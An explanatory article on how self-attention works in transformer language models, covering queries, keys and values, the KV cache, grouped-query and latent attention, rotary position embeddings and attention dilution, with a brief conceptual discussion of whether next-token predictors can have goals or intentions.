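# How self-attention combines context in transformer language models, and what this implies about goals and intentions

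## What a transformer language model computes

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. It then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A chatbot such as ChatGPT produces a whole answer this way. Nearly all such programs are transformers, a type of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose result depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the output fits a large body of examples.

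The transformer relies on self-attention, an operation that lets the computation at one word draw directly on the words before it. Self-attention also figures in a dispute about whether language models can have goals or intentions. Some people argue that a machine that only computes the next word, over and over, cannot have them. Others reply that "computes the next word" describes the output but not how the machine produces it. Judging either position requires knowing what the computation consists of.

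### From a sentence to the next token

A transformer language model first splits text into tokens, which are often words but can also be parts of words or punctuation marks. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (Williamson, 2026) splits "I've never tickled an echidna!" into ten tokens, with two for "tickled" and three for "echidna". If each word is a single token, the unfinished sentence "We rowed to the bank and" has six tokens.

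Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, has 50,257, and Google's Gemma 2 2B has 256,000 (Liu and Han, 2026, *ICA Lens*). For each token, the model stores a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding. Looking up the six tokens yields six vectors, one for each position, and the model also supplies information about word order. The vectors contain hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*).

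The six vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smallest GPT-2 and 96 in GPT-3. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (short for multilayer perceptron, an older and simpler kind of network). Both parts compute a vector for every position and add it to the one already there. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the step as a sum:

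h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the vector at position i after layer l, a(i, l) is what attention adds and f(i, l) is what the MLP adds. The running total h is called the residual stream. After the last layer, it equals the original embedding plus everything the layers have added. Elhage and colleagues think of it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and keeps what one layer adds available to later layers, unless one of them cancels it. The formula leaves out some rescaling steps. In most models the MLP works on the vector after attention has added to it, but in GPT-J the two run in parallel, according to *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023).

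The prediction comes from the last position, here the vector at "and". As *Failure by Interference* (2025) sets out, the model multiplies this vector by a table of weights, the unembedding matrix, and obtains one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. They can be any numbers, positive or negative, so a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j))

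where z(k) is the logit of token k and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the vocabulary held only "tied", "climbed" and "withdrew", with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be 67%, 24% and 9%. The program either takes the top token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is sampling. Many programs first divide the logits by a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5 the share of "tied" rises to 87%.

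A forward pass is one run of the model from tokens to probabilities. If it yields "tied", the text now has seven tokens, and the model runs again on all seven. Williamson points out that n new tokens require n forward passes in sequence, which explains why output tokens typically cost more than input tokens. Each run passes only the text to the next. Programs do store intermediate results for the earlier tokens, but only to avoid computing the same numbers twice.

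### Why the vector for "bank" has to change

If we change "rowed" to "drove", the sentence becomes "We drove to the bank and", but the lookup still gives "bank" the same vector. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) describes such a fixed vector as a blend of the word's senses, weighted by how often each occurs, which cannot identify the sense of any one occurrence. Yet good continuations of the two sentences differ. The text might go on with "tied up the boat" after "rowed" and "withdrew some cash" after "drove". Information from the verb therefore has to reach the later positions somewhere between the lookup and the logits.

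Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which embeds a token and computes the logits directly from that embedding. Such a model can at best learn which tokens tend to follow the current one, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Adding only MLP layers would not let it use earlier tokens, because an MLP processes each position separately. In *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the MLP expands the vector at each position from 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and reduces the result to 512 numbers. Only attention moves information between positions, and the MLP then processes the information gathered at each position.

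In a simplified picture of the boat sentence, attention copies information about rowing from "rowed" to "bank", an MLP at "bank" combines the two into a meaning closer to "edge of a river", and attention in a later layer copies the result to "and", where the model predicts the next token. Real models spread this work over many units. Where an attention unit reads and what it copies depend on the query, key and value, three further vectors at each position.

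Information moves only from earlier positions to later ones. During training, the model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it, so it must not have access to the token it is predicting. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The boy ate the", where a model that already had access to the next word in the training text, "apple", would have nothing to learn.

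Liu and Han traced both effects in GPT-2 Small. They wrote a paragraph with four uses of "bank" and broke the vector at each one into directions, many of which human annotators had labelled after inspecting the texts that activate them. At the embedding, the four vectors were identical. By layer 8, the labels at "Maya stopped at the bank" included "Financial" and one for currencies. The top label at "sitting on the grassy bank" was "Water", but "Financial" was still among the top five, so the model had not simply switched from one meaning to the other. The last use was in "first a bank with counters, accounts, and vaults, then a bank of earth". A human reader takes the second "bank" as a riverside, but financial labels remained prominent at that token because the model cannot use the later words "of earth" when computing its vector. The labels are working descriptions and the case is a single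 paragraph, but the result fits what the architecture requires.

### Attention before the transformer

Attention originated in machine translation. In 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, an intern at the University of Montreal, was working on English-to-French translation with neural networks, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is ‘Attention’ the Essence of Intelligence?* (2026). The networks of the time were recurrent, meaning they read a sentence one word at a time and updated a vector after each word. The final vector had to hold everything a second network needed to write the translation, however long the sentence was.

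Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this fixed-length vector was a bottleneck. Their network kept a vector for every source word. For each French word it produced, it computed new weights and took a weighted average of those vectors. Among networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the new design scored 26.75 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 17.82 for the older design. Only the older design's score fell sharply as sentences grew longer. One long test sentence said that a doctor's right to admit patients was "based on his status as a health care worker", but the older network ended its translation with the French for "according to his state of health".

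This network still processed the sentence word by word. Vaswani and colleagues dropped this recurrence and kept attention. A computer could then process all positions of a training text at once, and information could move between any two positions in one step instead of passing through every word between them. Their larger model trained for three and a half days on eight graphics processors and beat the best earlier English-to-German results by more than two BLEU points. The model had an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the translation. According to van Duijn and colleagues, most language models since then keep only the decoder, which treats the prompt and its continuation as one sequence.

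### Finding information and showing that it is used

Researchers study these networks through their activations, the vectors computed during a forward pass. A feature is a direction in the activations that stands for a recognisable concept, such as water. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect one piece of information in activations. The probe in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) multiplies an activation by learned weights and converts the result into a probability that the information is present. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but later layers may not use it. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to intervene in the computation. In ablation, they remove a component, for instance by setting its output to zero, and measure what changes. Activation patching, as *A Philosophical Introduction to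 Language Models* (2024) explains it, takes three runs. Researchers run the model on an original input and save its activations, run it on an altered input, then repeat the altered run with one saved activation in place of its counterpart. If the output moves back towards the original, that activation accounts for part of the difference between the two outputs. In steering, researchers strengthen or weaken a feature during a run to see how the output changes.

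A word's vectors in two different sentences can move closer together while the model's predictions move further apart. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared words such as "bank" across pairs of sentences in three models. In GPT-2 Small, the average distance between a word's two vectors rose from 0.07 in early layers to 0.22 in the middle ones, then fell to 0.17 in late ones. The predictions kept diverging through the late layers, so the fall in distance did not mean that the model was losing the distinction. The team then swapped vectors between the two sentences and counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the donor sentence. About a third matched for swaps in early layers, more than three quarters in the middle and about 97% in late layers.

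That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because the logits at a position depend only on that position's final vector, so completely swapping that vector must also swap the prediction. Swaps in the middle layers are more informative, since several layers of processing still follow. The method also cannot work on one of the published sentence pairs. "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing" differ only after "bank", so the two vectors at "bank" are identical and swapping them changes nothing. The ablations are even harder to interpret, because zeroing the residual stream at an early layer of GPT-2 Small removed nearly all of the difference between the two vectors along with everything else in the stream.

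### Objective, goal and intention

During training, the loss for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token was "tied" and the model had given it 67%, the loss is about 0.4; at 9% it would be about 2.4. The training objective is to lower the average loss over many tokens, and training adjusts the parameters to do this. Developers then adapt the model further in post-training, often with a different objective. According to *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), chatbots maximise a score for how suitable a text is as a continuation of the dialogue. Both objectives belong to the training procedure. When the finished model runs, the forward pass does not compute the loss, and a new sentence has no correct next token to compare with.

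A simple training objective does not imply a simple mechanism. Williamson hides one symbol in a proof from an algebraic geometry textbook. A reader who knows some geometry and has the previous page can be almost sure what the symbol is, but a reader who knows only that the text is a proof cannot. He concludes that a system that is very good at predicting tokens must have some sort of understanding. That conclusion is open to dispute, but the example shows that training a model to predict the next token does not limit what the prediction may involve.

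Here, a goal is a state inside the system that directs its behaviour towards an outcome. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) distinguishes the objective that training uses to select a system from the objective the system itself uses, if it has one. The paper draws a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, but people who use contraception pursue other aims. Similarly, training a model to predict the next token could give it some other goal, or none. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) says that "reduce training loss" is the obvious candidate for a language model's drive, but that we would not necessarily expect such an abstract goal to be psychological.

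An intention is a commitment that lasts and guides the choice of means. The philosopher Michael Bratman treats intentions as elements of partial plans, which help organise activity over time, according to a summary by his publisher, CSLI Publications. Someone who intends to fly to Rome on Friday does not reconsider the trip every morning, has to find a ticket, and cannot also plan to spend Friday in Oslo. In a lecture abstract in Lund University's *2016 Michael Bratman*, Bratman calls the corresponding norms stability, means-end coherence and consistency. These norms do not apply to desires, since people often want things they cannot have together. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* uses such theories to distinguish intentions from mere objectives, and holds that today's chatbots may well lack the intentions that ordinarily lie behind speech.

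Suppose a model continues the story of the rowing boat. Training lowered its loss on similar stories, which is a fact about the objective. If some internal state pushed the text towards a rescue, and kept doing so after a user's interruption closed off one route to it, that state would count as a goal. To have an intention, the model would also have to settle on one ending early, keep to it from token to token, avoid sentences that ruled it out and choose steps that led to it. The next token after "We rowed to the bank and" could be "tied" in all three cases, so a single output cannot distinguish them.

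## How one attention layer works

An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which carry out the same calculation with different parameters. At each position in the text, a head gives a weight to every position up to and including that one, averages information from those positions according to the weights and adds the result to the residual stream. The central part of the calculation fits into one formula, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017:

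softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Q, K and V are tables of numbers with one row per token. Their rows are the queries, keys and values respectively, and d_k is the number of entries in each key. The three tokens "Sally", "smiled" and "she" can illustrate the formula. A model can continue the text after "she" better if information about Sally has reached the position of "she".

### Queries, keys and values

A head starts from the residual stream. Let x(i) be the vector at position i, after a rescaling step that keeps its overall size steady. The head multiplies this vector by three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V:

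q(i) = x(i) W_Q,  k(i) = x(i) W_K,  v(i) = x(i) W_V

Each multiplication is a projection, meaning every number in the result is a weighted sum of the numbers in x(i). The query q(i) determines which positions the head reads for position i. The key k(i) determines which queries position i matches, and the value v(i) is what the head passes on when it reads position i. Training sets the three matrices, which then stay the same for every position and every text. The "self" in self-attention means that queries, keys and values all come from the same text. In a translation model, some layers instead take the queries from the translation and the keys and values from the source sentence.

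*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives the full dimensions of six open models. In the 32-billion-parameter model, x(i) has 5,120 numbers and each query, key and value has 128, so a single W_Q has 655,360 parameters. The model has 64 layers with 64 heads each. These models are a convenient example because their attention is close to the textbook version. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven leading open-weight models in September 2026, and only the largest K2-Horizon model used ordinary attention over all earlier tokens in every layer.

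In the example, each query and key has four numbers, and each value has two. The query at "she" is (2, 0, 2, 0). The table shows how the head computes its attention weights from this query.

| Token | Key | Dot product with the query | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sally | (2, 0, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| smiled | (0, 1, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 1) |
| she | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (1, 1) |

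### From dot products to weights

The dot product of two vectors multiplies them number by number and adds up the results. For "Sally" this gives 2×2 + 0×0 + 2×0 + 0×1 = 4. The dot product is large when query and key have large numbers of the same sign in the same places. If the first number in a key meant "refers to a person", the query at "she" would match "Sally" strongly, "she" itself less and "smiled" not at all. The numbers in a real key are not labelled this way. Most current models also rotate queries and keys according to their positions in the text, which the example leaves out.

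The head then divides each dot product by √d_k, here 2. To explain why, Vaswani and colleagues assume that the numbers in a query and a key are independent and random, with mean 0 and variance 1. Each product of two such numbers also has mean 0 and variance 1. Variances of independent terms add, so the dot product has variance d_k and a typical size of √d_k. With keys of 64 numbers, as in the original transformer, dot products of 8 or −8 would be ordinary. Dividing by √d_k makes the typical size 1, however long the keys are.

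Large scores are a problem for the softmax, which here turns scores into weights just as it turns logits into probabilities. If a head compares two positions whose scores differ by 8, one of them gets 99.97% of the weight. Training measures how much a small change in each parameter would change the loss, and here a small change in the scores has almost no effect. The slope of a weight w with respect to its own score is w(1 − w), which is about 0.0003 in this case. If the scores differ by 1, the larger weight is 73% and the slope is about 0.2, several hundred times as steep. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this was why, in an earlier comparison, unscaled dot products did worse with long keys than Bahdanau's method, which computes each score with a small neural network.

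In the example, raising e to the scaled scores 2, 0 and 1 gives 7.39, 1 and 2.72. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. Without the scaling, "Sally" would get a weight of 0.87 instead of 0.67.

The weights are always positive and always add up to 1. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to all three would change nothing. McCormick, in *Patterns and Messages*, describes the softmax as a competition between tokens for this reason. Because the weights must add up to 1, a standard head always reads from some position, even when no earlier position has anything useful for it. In many models, most of the weight then goes to the first token. Some newer models multiply each head's output by a gate, which is a number or set of numbers computed from the current input. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token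 Context?* (2026), this allows a head to output nothing.

### The causal mask

The formula would also let a position read later tokens. A language model prevents this with a causal mask, which sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax. Those positions get no weight, because e to the power of minus infinity is 0. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes the mask as a table M that the program adds to the scores, with 0 where reading is allowed and minus infinity where it is not.

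The mask has no effect at "she", the last token, but it changes the weights at "smiled". Suppose the query at "smiled" is (2, 2, 0, 0), which gives scaled scores of 2, 1 and 1 for "Sally", "smiled" and "she". Without the mask, the weights would be 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. With it, they are 0.73, 0.27 and 0. The remaining weights still add up to 1 because the mask comes before the softmax. "Sally" has no tokens before it, so its weight on itself is 1 in every head.

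The layer does all of this for every position at once. QKᵀ is a square table of the dot products of every query with every key, and each row becomes one position's weights. For a text of 1,000 tokens, each head's table has a million entries, and the mask removes a little under half of them. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of entries.

### Back into the residual stream

The head uses its weights to average the values. At "she" this gives

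0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.09 × (0, 1) + 0.24 × (1, 1) ≈ (0.91, 0.33)

The result is close to the value of "Sally", with some of "she" and a little of "smiled" mixed in. It has only two numbers, but the residual stream is wider, so a fourth matrix, the output projection W_O, converts it to the right width. Suppose the residual stream in this toy model has four numbers per position and the two rows of W_O are (1, 0, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 0, 0). The head's output is then 0.91 times the first row plus 0.33 times the second, or (0.91, 0.33, 0, 1.82). The layer adds this to the vector already at "she". In K2-Horizon's 32-billion-parameter model, the same step turns 128 numbers into 5,120.

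The head could also multiply each value by W_O before averaging and get the same answer. McCormick calls each resulting vector a "message". In the example, the message from "Sally" is (1, 0, 0, 2) for every later position that reads it, and the query at a later position, such as "she", affects only the message's weight. McCormick also suggests that some messages may do little for the prediction at their own position and serve mainly to influence later predictions. The formula allows this because any later position can read the value at "Sally", but it takes experiments to find out whether trained models do this.

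### Two circuits in one head

The four matrices work in two pairs. Writing out the score in terms of the residual stream gives

score(i, j) = x(i) W_Q W_Kᵀ x(j)ᵀ / √d_k

and writing out what the head adds at position i, with w(i, j) for the attention weights, gives

added(i) = Σ w(i, j) x(j) W_V W_O

where the sum runs over positions j up to i. W_Q and W_K occur only in the score, and only as a product. W_V and W_O occur only in the second formula, also as a product. Elhage and colleagues call the first product the QK circuit and the second the OV circuit. The QK circuit decides where the head attends, and the OV circuit decides what information it moves from there. Programs do not actually multiply the matrices together in advance. McCormick works out that for a model of width 4,096 with 128 numbers per head, the combined W_V W_O would need 16 million multiplications per token, while applying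 W_V and then W_O needs one million. The narrow middle step also limits the head, which can only read from and write to a 128-dimensional part of the stream.

This separation can cause errors in a model's predictions. Elhage and colleagues trained models with a single attention layer and no MLPs, and read the effect of each head directly from its matrices. Some heads had learned phrases such as "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". At "in" or "at", the QK circuit attends back to "keep", and the OV circuit raises the logits of words that often complete such phrases. But the OV circuit has no access to the current token, so it raises both "mind" and "bay" in either case, which also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found such errors frequently. A single head cannot correct them, though other parts of a deeper model can.

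The same work shows how to describe what an OV circuit does without running the model on any text. Combining the circuit with the embedding and unembedding matrices gives a table with one entry for each pair of tokens. Each entry is the amount by which attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of the other. If the entries that pair a token with itself are mostly large and positive, the head copies what it attends to. By a summary measure of this table, 10 of the 12 heads in one small model were copying heads. Elhage and colleagues caution that a head can score as copying on average and still lower the logits of some tokens it attends to. The table is also very large, with about 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

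Attention weights alone are therefore weak evidence of what a head contributes. A large weight from "she" to "Sally" doesn't prove that the head identifies who "she" is. As *Query-Key and Output-Value Circuits* points out, a head can attend to the right token and write something irrelevant. It can also write a vector that makes the model less likely to predict the token the head attends to. A claim about what the head does needs evidence about the vector it adds and about how later components use that vector.

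The second formula also shows that, once the weights are fixed, the head's output is linear in its input vectors, so contributions add up. Suppose an earlier layer adds something to the vector at "Sally" that changes its value from (1, 0) to (1, 2). With the weights held at 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, the second number in the head's result rises by about 1.33, twice the weight on "Sally", and nothing else changes. The head's nonlinear behaviour comes from its weights, which change if the same addition also changes the key of "Sally" to (0, 0, 0, 1). The score of "Sally" then falls to 0, the weights become 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58, and the contributions of all three tokens change.

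Elhage and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which a model made of attention layers runs twice. The first run records every attention weight, and the second keeps the weights frozen at the recorded values. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens, so one can calculate exactly how much each token contributed through each head. This does not explain why the weights took those values, which is often harder. In real models, more than the attention weights would have to be frozen. Elhage and colleagues set aside the rescaling step before each layer, and MLPs are not linear. The 36-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model has a gate on its attention and picks 4 of 64 sets of value parameters for each token, so the gate and the picks would also have to stay fixed.

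### Many heads instead of one

Vaswani and colleagues describe the end of an attention layer as follows. The program places the results of all heads end to end in one long vector and multiplies it by one large output matrix. This sounds as if the heads were blended in a final step, but the arithmetic is simpler. Suppose a second head in the example produces (0.2, 0.5) at "she". The long vector is (0.91, 0.33, 0.2, 0.5), and the large matrix has four rows. The first two rows only ever multiply numbers from the first head, and the last two only multiply numbers from the second. The product is therefore

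r₁ W_O¹ + r₂ W_O²

where r₁ and r₂ are the two results and W_O¹ and W_O² are the two halves of the matrix. Elhage and colleagues use this identity to treat heads as independent units. All heads in a layer read the same residual stream, none of them uses the output of another, and the layer adds up what they write. Researchers can therefore remove one head, or replace its output with one from another run, and leave the other heads in that layer exactly as they were.

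Additivity does not guarantee that each head has its own function. Later layers read the sum of the heads' outputs, so two heads can share a function or partly cancel each other, and a head that looks meaningless alone may be part of a group with a clear function. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* tested this on transformers trained on artificial sequences in which several hidden factors changed independently. The correct calculation was known and updated each factor separately. The trained models kept the factors apart in the residual stream, but they did not need to divide the updates between heads by factor, because the task only constrained the total that the heads wrote.

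A layer has many heads because each head can produce only one weighted average per position. At "she", it may be useful to know both who the person is and what she just did. One head could give "Sally" and "smiled" half the weight each, producing (0.5, 0.5). But two tokens that both had the value (0.5, 0.5) would produce the same result, so later layers could not recover which token had supplied what. Two heads can read the two tokens separately, and their output projections can write to different parts of the residual stream.

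Splitting a wide head into narrow ones costs almost nothing extra. The original transformer had eight heads with 64 numbers each, and one head with 512 numbers would have needed about the same amount of computation. Vaswani and colleagues compared several such divisions on English-to-German translation:

| Heads | Numbers per head | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 24.9 |
| 4 | 128 | 25.5 |
| 8 | 64 | 25.8 |
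| 16 | 32 | 25.8 |
| 32 | 16 | 25.4 |

The drop at 32 heads suggests that comparing only 16 numbers is too crude. A separate test kept eight heads and shortened only the queries and keys, from 64 numbers to 16, and the score fell from 25.8 to 25.1. These are single scores for small translation models, so a difference of 0.3 may not mean much, but the loss from using one head is larger. Current models use wider heads and more of them. The 64 heads in a layer of K2-Horizon's 32-billion-parameter model have 8,192 numbers in total, more than the 5,120 in the residual stream.

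### The KV cache

When a model adds a word after "she", attention at the new position uses that position's own query and the keys and values of all four tokens. The causal mask prevents "Sally", "smiled" and "she" from depending on later tokens, so their residual streams, keys and values stay the same in every layer. The program therefore stores the old keys and values in the KV cache instead of computing them again. At each step, it computes one new query, key and value per head, appends the key and value to the cache, and compares the query with every key stored there. It does not need to store old queries, because only their own positions used them.

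The cache holds more than the words, although the program could recompute all of it from the text. The values at "she" in a late layer are computed from a residual stream that many earlier layers have added to, and each later position can read those values. So when a model writes the fortieth word of an answer, it can use intermediate results from the first thirty-nine as well as the words themselves. This matters for whether a model can prepare a word in advance and use the preparation later.

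The size of the cache follows from a simple count. Each token needs one key and one value for every separate set of keys and values in every layer:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

If each of the 64 heads in K2-Horizon's 32-billion-parameter model had its own keys and values, storing them at the usual two bytes per number would take 2 × 64 × 64 × 128 × 2 bytes, or 2 MiB (about two million bytes), for each token. A text of 131,072 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel, would take 256 GiB, compared with 70 GB for the model's parameters.

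Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya (2026), in *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size*, checked the formula on three older models with about seven billion parameters each and found that the cache was exactly the predicted size. The original LLaMA 7B, in which every head has its own keys and values, uses 512 KiB per token. On a graphics processor with 16 GB of memory, its cache reached 8 GiB at about 16,000 tokens, and at twice that length the program ran out of memory. Generating each token took 48 milliseconds with a short text and 156 with the 16,000-token text. This slowdown came largely from software that copied the whole cache at every step, which a better program would avoid.

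### Sharing and compressing keys and values

K2-Horizon's actual cache is an eighth of the size calculated above because the model uses grouped-query attention, in which heads share keys and values. The 64 heads in each layer form eight groups of eight. Each group has one W_K and one W_V, but every head keeps its own W_Q and part of W_O. The cache takes 256 KiB per token, or 32 GiB for the 131,072-token text. The number of parameters does not affect the cache size. The largest K2-Horizon model has more than ten times as many parameters but needs slightly less cache, 244 KiB per token, because it has 61 layers and the same eight key-value heads.

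Heads that share keys can still attend to different places. In the Sally example, a second head with the same keys and the query (0, 2, 0, 2) would give "smiled" a weight of 0.84, while the original head gives most of its weight to "Sally". The heads can also produce different outputs, since each has its own output projection. But they cannot freely extract different information from the same token, because all eight share one value of only 128 numbers. Singh (2026), in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, stresses that the softmax is still exact and only the parameters are less free. In the extreme case, multi-query attention, all heads in a layer share one set of keys and values.

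Multi-head latent attention, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced with its V2 model, compresses keys and values instead. At each position, the layer multiplies x(i) by a matrix that reduces it to a short vector c(i), the latent. Further matrices, different for each head, turn the latent into that head's key and value. The program stores only c(i). It might seem that it would have to rebuild all the keys and values at every step, but as Tan and colleagues explain, it can avoid this. If W_UK is the matrix that turns the latent into a key, then

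q(i) · k(j) = q(i) W_UKᵀ c(j)ᵀ

The program can multiply the new query by W_UKᵀ once and compare the result directly with every stored latent. It can also average the latents first and then apply the value matrix and W_O. Both shortcuts work because the matrices in the QK and OV circuits only matter as products. Rotating keys by position would prevent the first shortcut, because the rotation comes between the query and key matrices and differs from token to token. Models that rotate keys therefore store a small separate key for position, shared by all heads, next to the latent.

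The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), only 24 of its 93 layers use this kind of attention, with latents of 512 numbers. The other 69 keep a summary whose size does not grow with the text. The growing part of the cache is therefore 24 × 512 × 2 bytes, or 24 KiB per token. *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists 27 KiB for a model derived from Kimi K3, and 64 extra numbers per layer would explain the difference. The table compares Kimi K3 with K2-Horizon's 32-billion-parameter model and two hypothetical versions of that model.

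| Design | Numbers stored per token and layer | Layers with a growing cache | Cache per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon 32B if no heads shared | 16,384 | 64 | 2 MiB |
| K2-Horizon 32B as published (grouped-query) | 2,048 | 64 | 256 KiB |
| K2-Horizon 32B with one key-value head (multi-query) | 256 | 64 | 32 KiB |
| Kimi K3 (latent) | 512 | 24 | 24 KiB |

Per layer, Kimi K3's latent is a quarter of the size of K2-Horizon's shared keys and values. The rest of the saving comes from having fewer layers with a growing cache. Multi-query attention would store even less per layer, but all heads would share one key and one value of 128 numbers each. In latent attention, each head computes its own key and value from the latent's 512 numbers.

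Experiments are needed to tell whether compression harms the model. *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* reports tests by DeepSeek in which grouped-query attention did somewhat worse than separate keys and values for every head, and latent attention did better than both. However, DeepSeek was testing its own design, and many strong models, including K2-Horizon, still use grouped-query attention. The two designs are also more similar than they look, because eight heads that share a key have, in effect, eight identical copies of it, which are easy to compress. Tan and colleagues describe a method called TransMLA that uses this to convert a trained grouped-query model into a latent-attention model, followed by some further training.

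In all of these designs, the cache still grows in proportion to the length of the text. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) calculates that Llama-3-70B, which uses grouped-query attention in all 80 layers, would need a 328 GB cache for a text of a million tokens, more than the combined memory of four high-end H100 processors. Kimi K3 would need about 25 GB for the same text.

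## Word order, distance and long contexts

The score a head gives an earlier token depends only on the vectors at the two positions. If those vectors carry no information about position, the head treats the text as an unordered collection of tokens. For example, if each word is one token, a first-layer head at "and" has the same query and the same four keys and values in "dogs chase cats and" as in "cats chase dogs and". It therefore gives each word the same weight in both sentences and computes the same average. The MLP at "and" can't recover the order from that average.

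The causal mask supplies some information about order. In the first sentence, "chase" can attend only to "dogs" and itself, and in the second only to "cats" and itself. The vectors at "chase" therefore differ after the first layer, and a second-layer head at "and" can pick up the difference. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) notes that, apart from such effects of the mask, attention does not depend on the order of its input. But the mask is a poor measure of distance. A head that spreads its weight evenly gives the first token 1/10 at the tenth position and 1/11 at the eleventh, but the weights at later positions, such as 1/1,000 and 1/1,001, are much harder to tell apart.

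GPT-2 stores one learned vector for each position, up to a fixed maximum, and adds it to the embedding of the token at that position. Attention heads can then use position like any other information in the residual stream. But this design doesn't make the step from position 4 to position 5 resemble the step from 104 to 105, so the model has to learn both during training.

### Rotary position embeddings

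Most current models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which build distance into the score itself. The head splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. At position m, it turns the query's arrow by m times a fixed angle θ. At position n, it turns the key's arrow by n times the same angle. The arrows keep their lengths. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them. If that angle was φ before the turns, it is φ + mθ − nθ afterwards, so the pair contributes

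|q| |k| cos(φ + (m − n)θ)

to the dot product. The positions m and n enter only through their difference. The whole dot product is a sum of such terms, so it too depends on the distance between the tokens and not on where they stand in the text.

Suppose θ is 30° and both arrows are (1, 0) before the turns. At positions 5 and 3, the head turns them by 150° and 90°, so the angle between them is 60° and their dot product is 0.5. The dot product is also 0.5 at positions 105 and 103, which are the same distance apart. At a distance of one token it is 0.87, and at three tokens it is 0. The matrices W_Q and W_K can change the distance at which the score is highest. If they produce a query arrow that starts 30° behind the key arrow, the score peaks at a distance of one, and the head tends to attend to the previous token.

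A single pair would make some distances look the same. At 30° per token, for example, a distance of 12 looks like a distance of 0. RoPE therefore turns different pairs at different speeds. With keys of 128 numbers and the base parameter at its common setting of 10,000, the fastest pair completes a turn in about six tokens and the slowest in about 54,000. Raising the base to a million stretches the slowest turn to about five million tokens. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, made this change when they extended their models to 32,000 tokens, and then trained them on another 80 billion tokens.

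*AdaRoPE* (2026) proposes adjusting the rotation speeds for each head, because not every head needs the same ones. DeepSeek's newest design, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), rotates only the last 64 numbers of each query and key, so the remaining numbers compare content regardless of distance. The model also uses the same stored vector as both key and value, which would put each token's absolute position into the head's output. To prevent this, the model rotates the output back by the position of the token that is attending, which leaves only the relative distance.

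### Dilution

RoPE allows a head to compare tokens at any distance, but a longer text contains more tokens that compete for the head's attention. Suppose one relevant token has a score that exceeds the scores of N other tokens by Δ. If the others all have the same score, the softmax gives the relevant token a weight of

w = 1 / (1 + N e^(−Δ))

| Competing tokens | Weight if the lead is 5 | Lead needed for a weight of 0.9 |
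|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 9.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 11.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.0015 | 13.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 16.0 |

This effect is called attention dilution. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that, to keep its share of attention, the target token's lead in score has to grow with the logarithm of the number of tokens. A longer text also makes it more likely that some irrelevant token gets a high score by chance. In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026), a version of the formula that lets competing tokens have unequal scores fitted the measured weights well when the target was one, two or three positions back (R² of 0.91 to 0.94, where 1 is a perfect fit).

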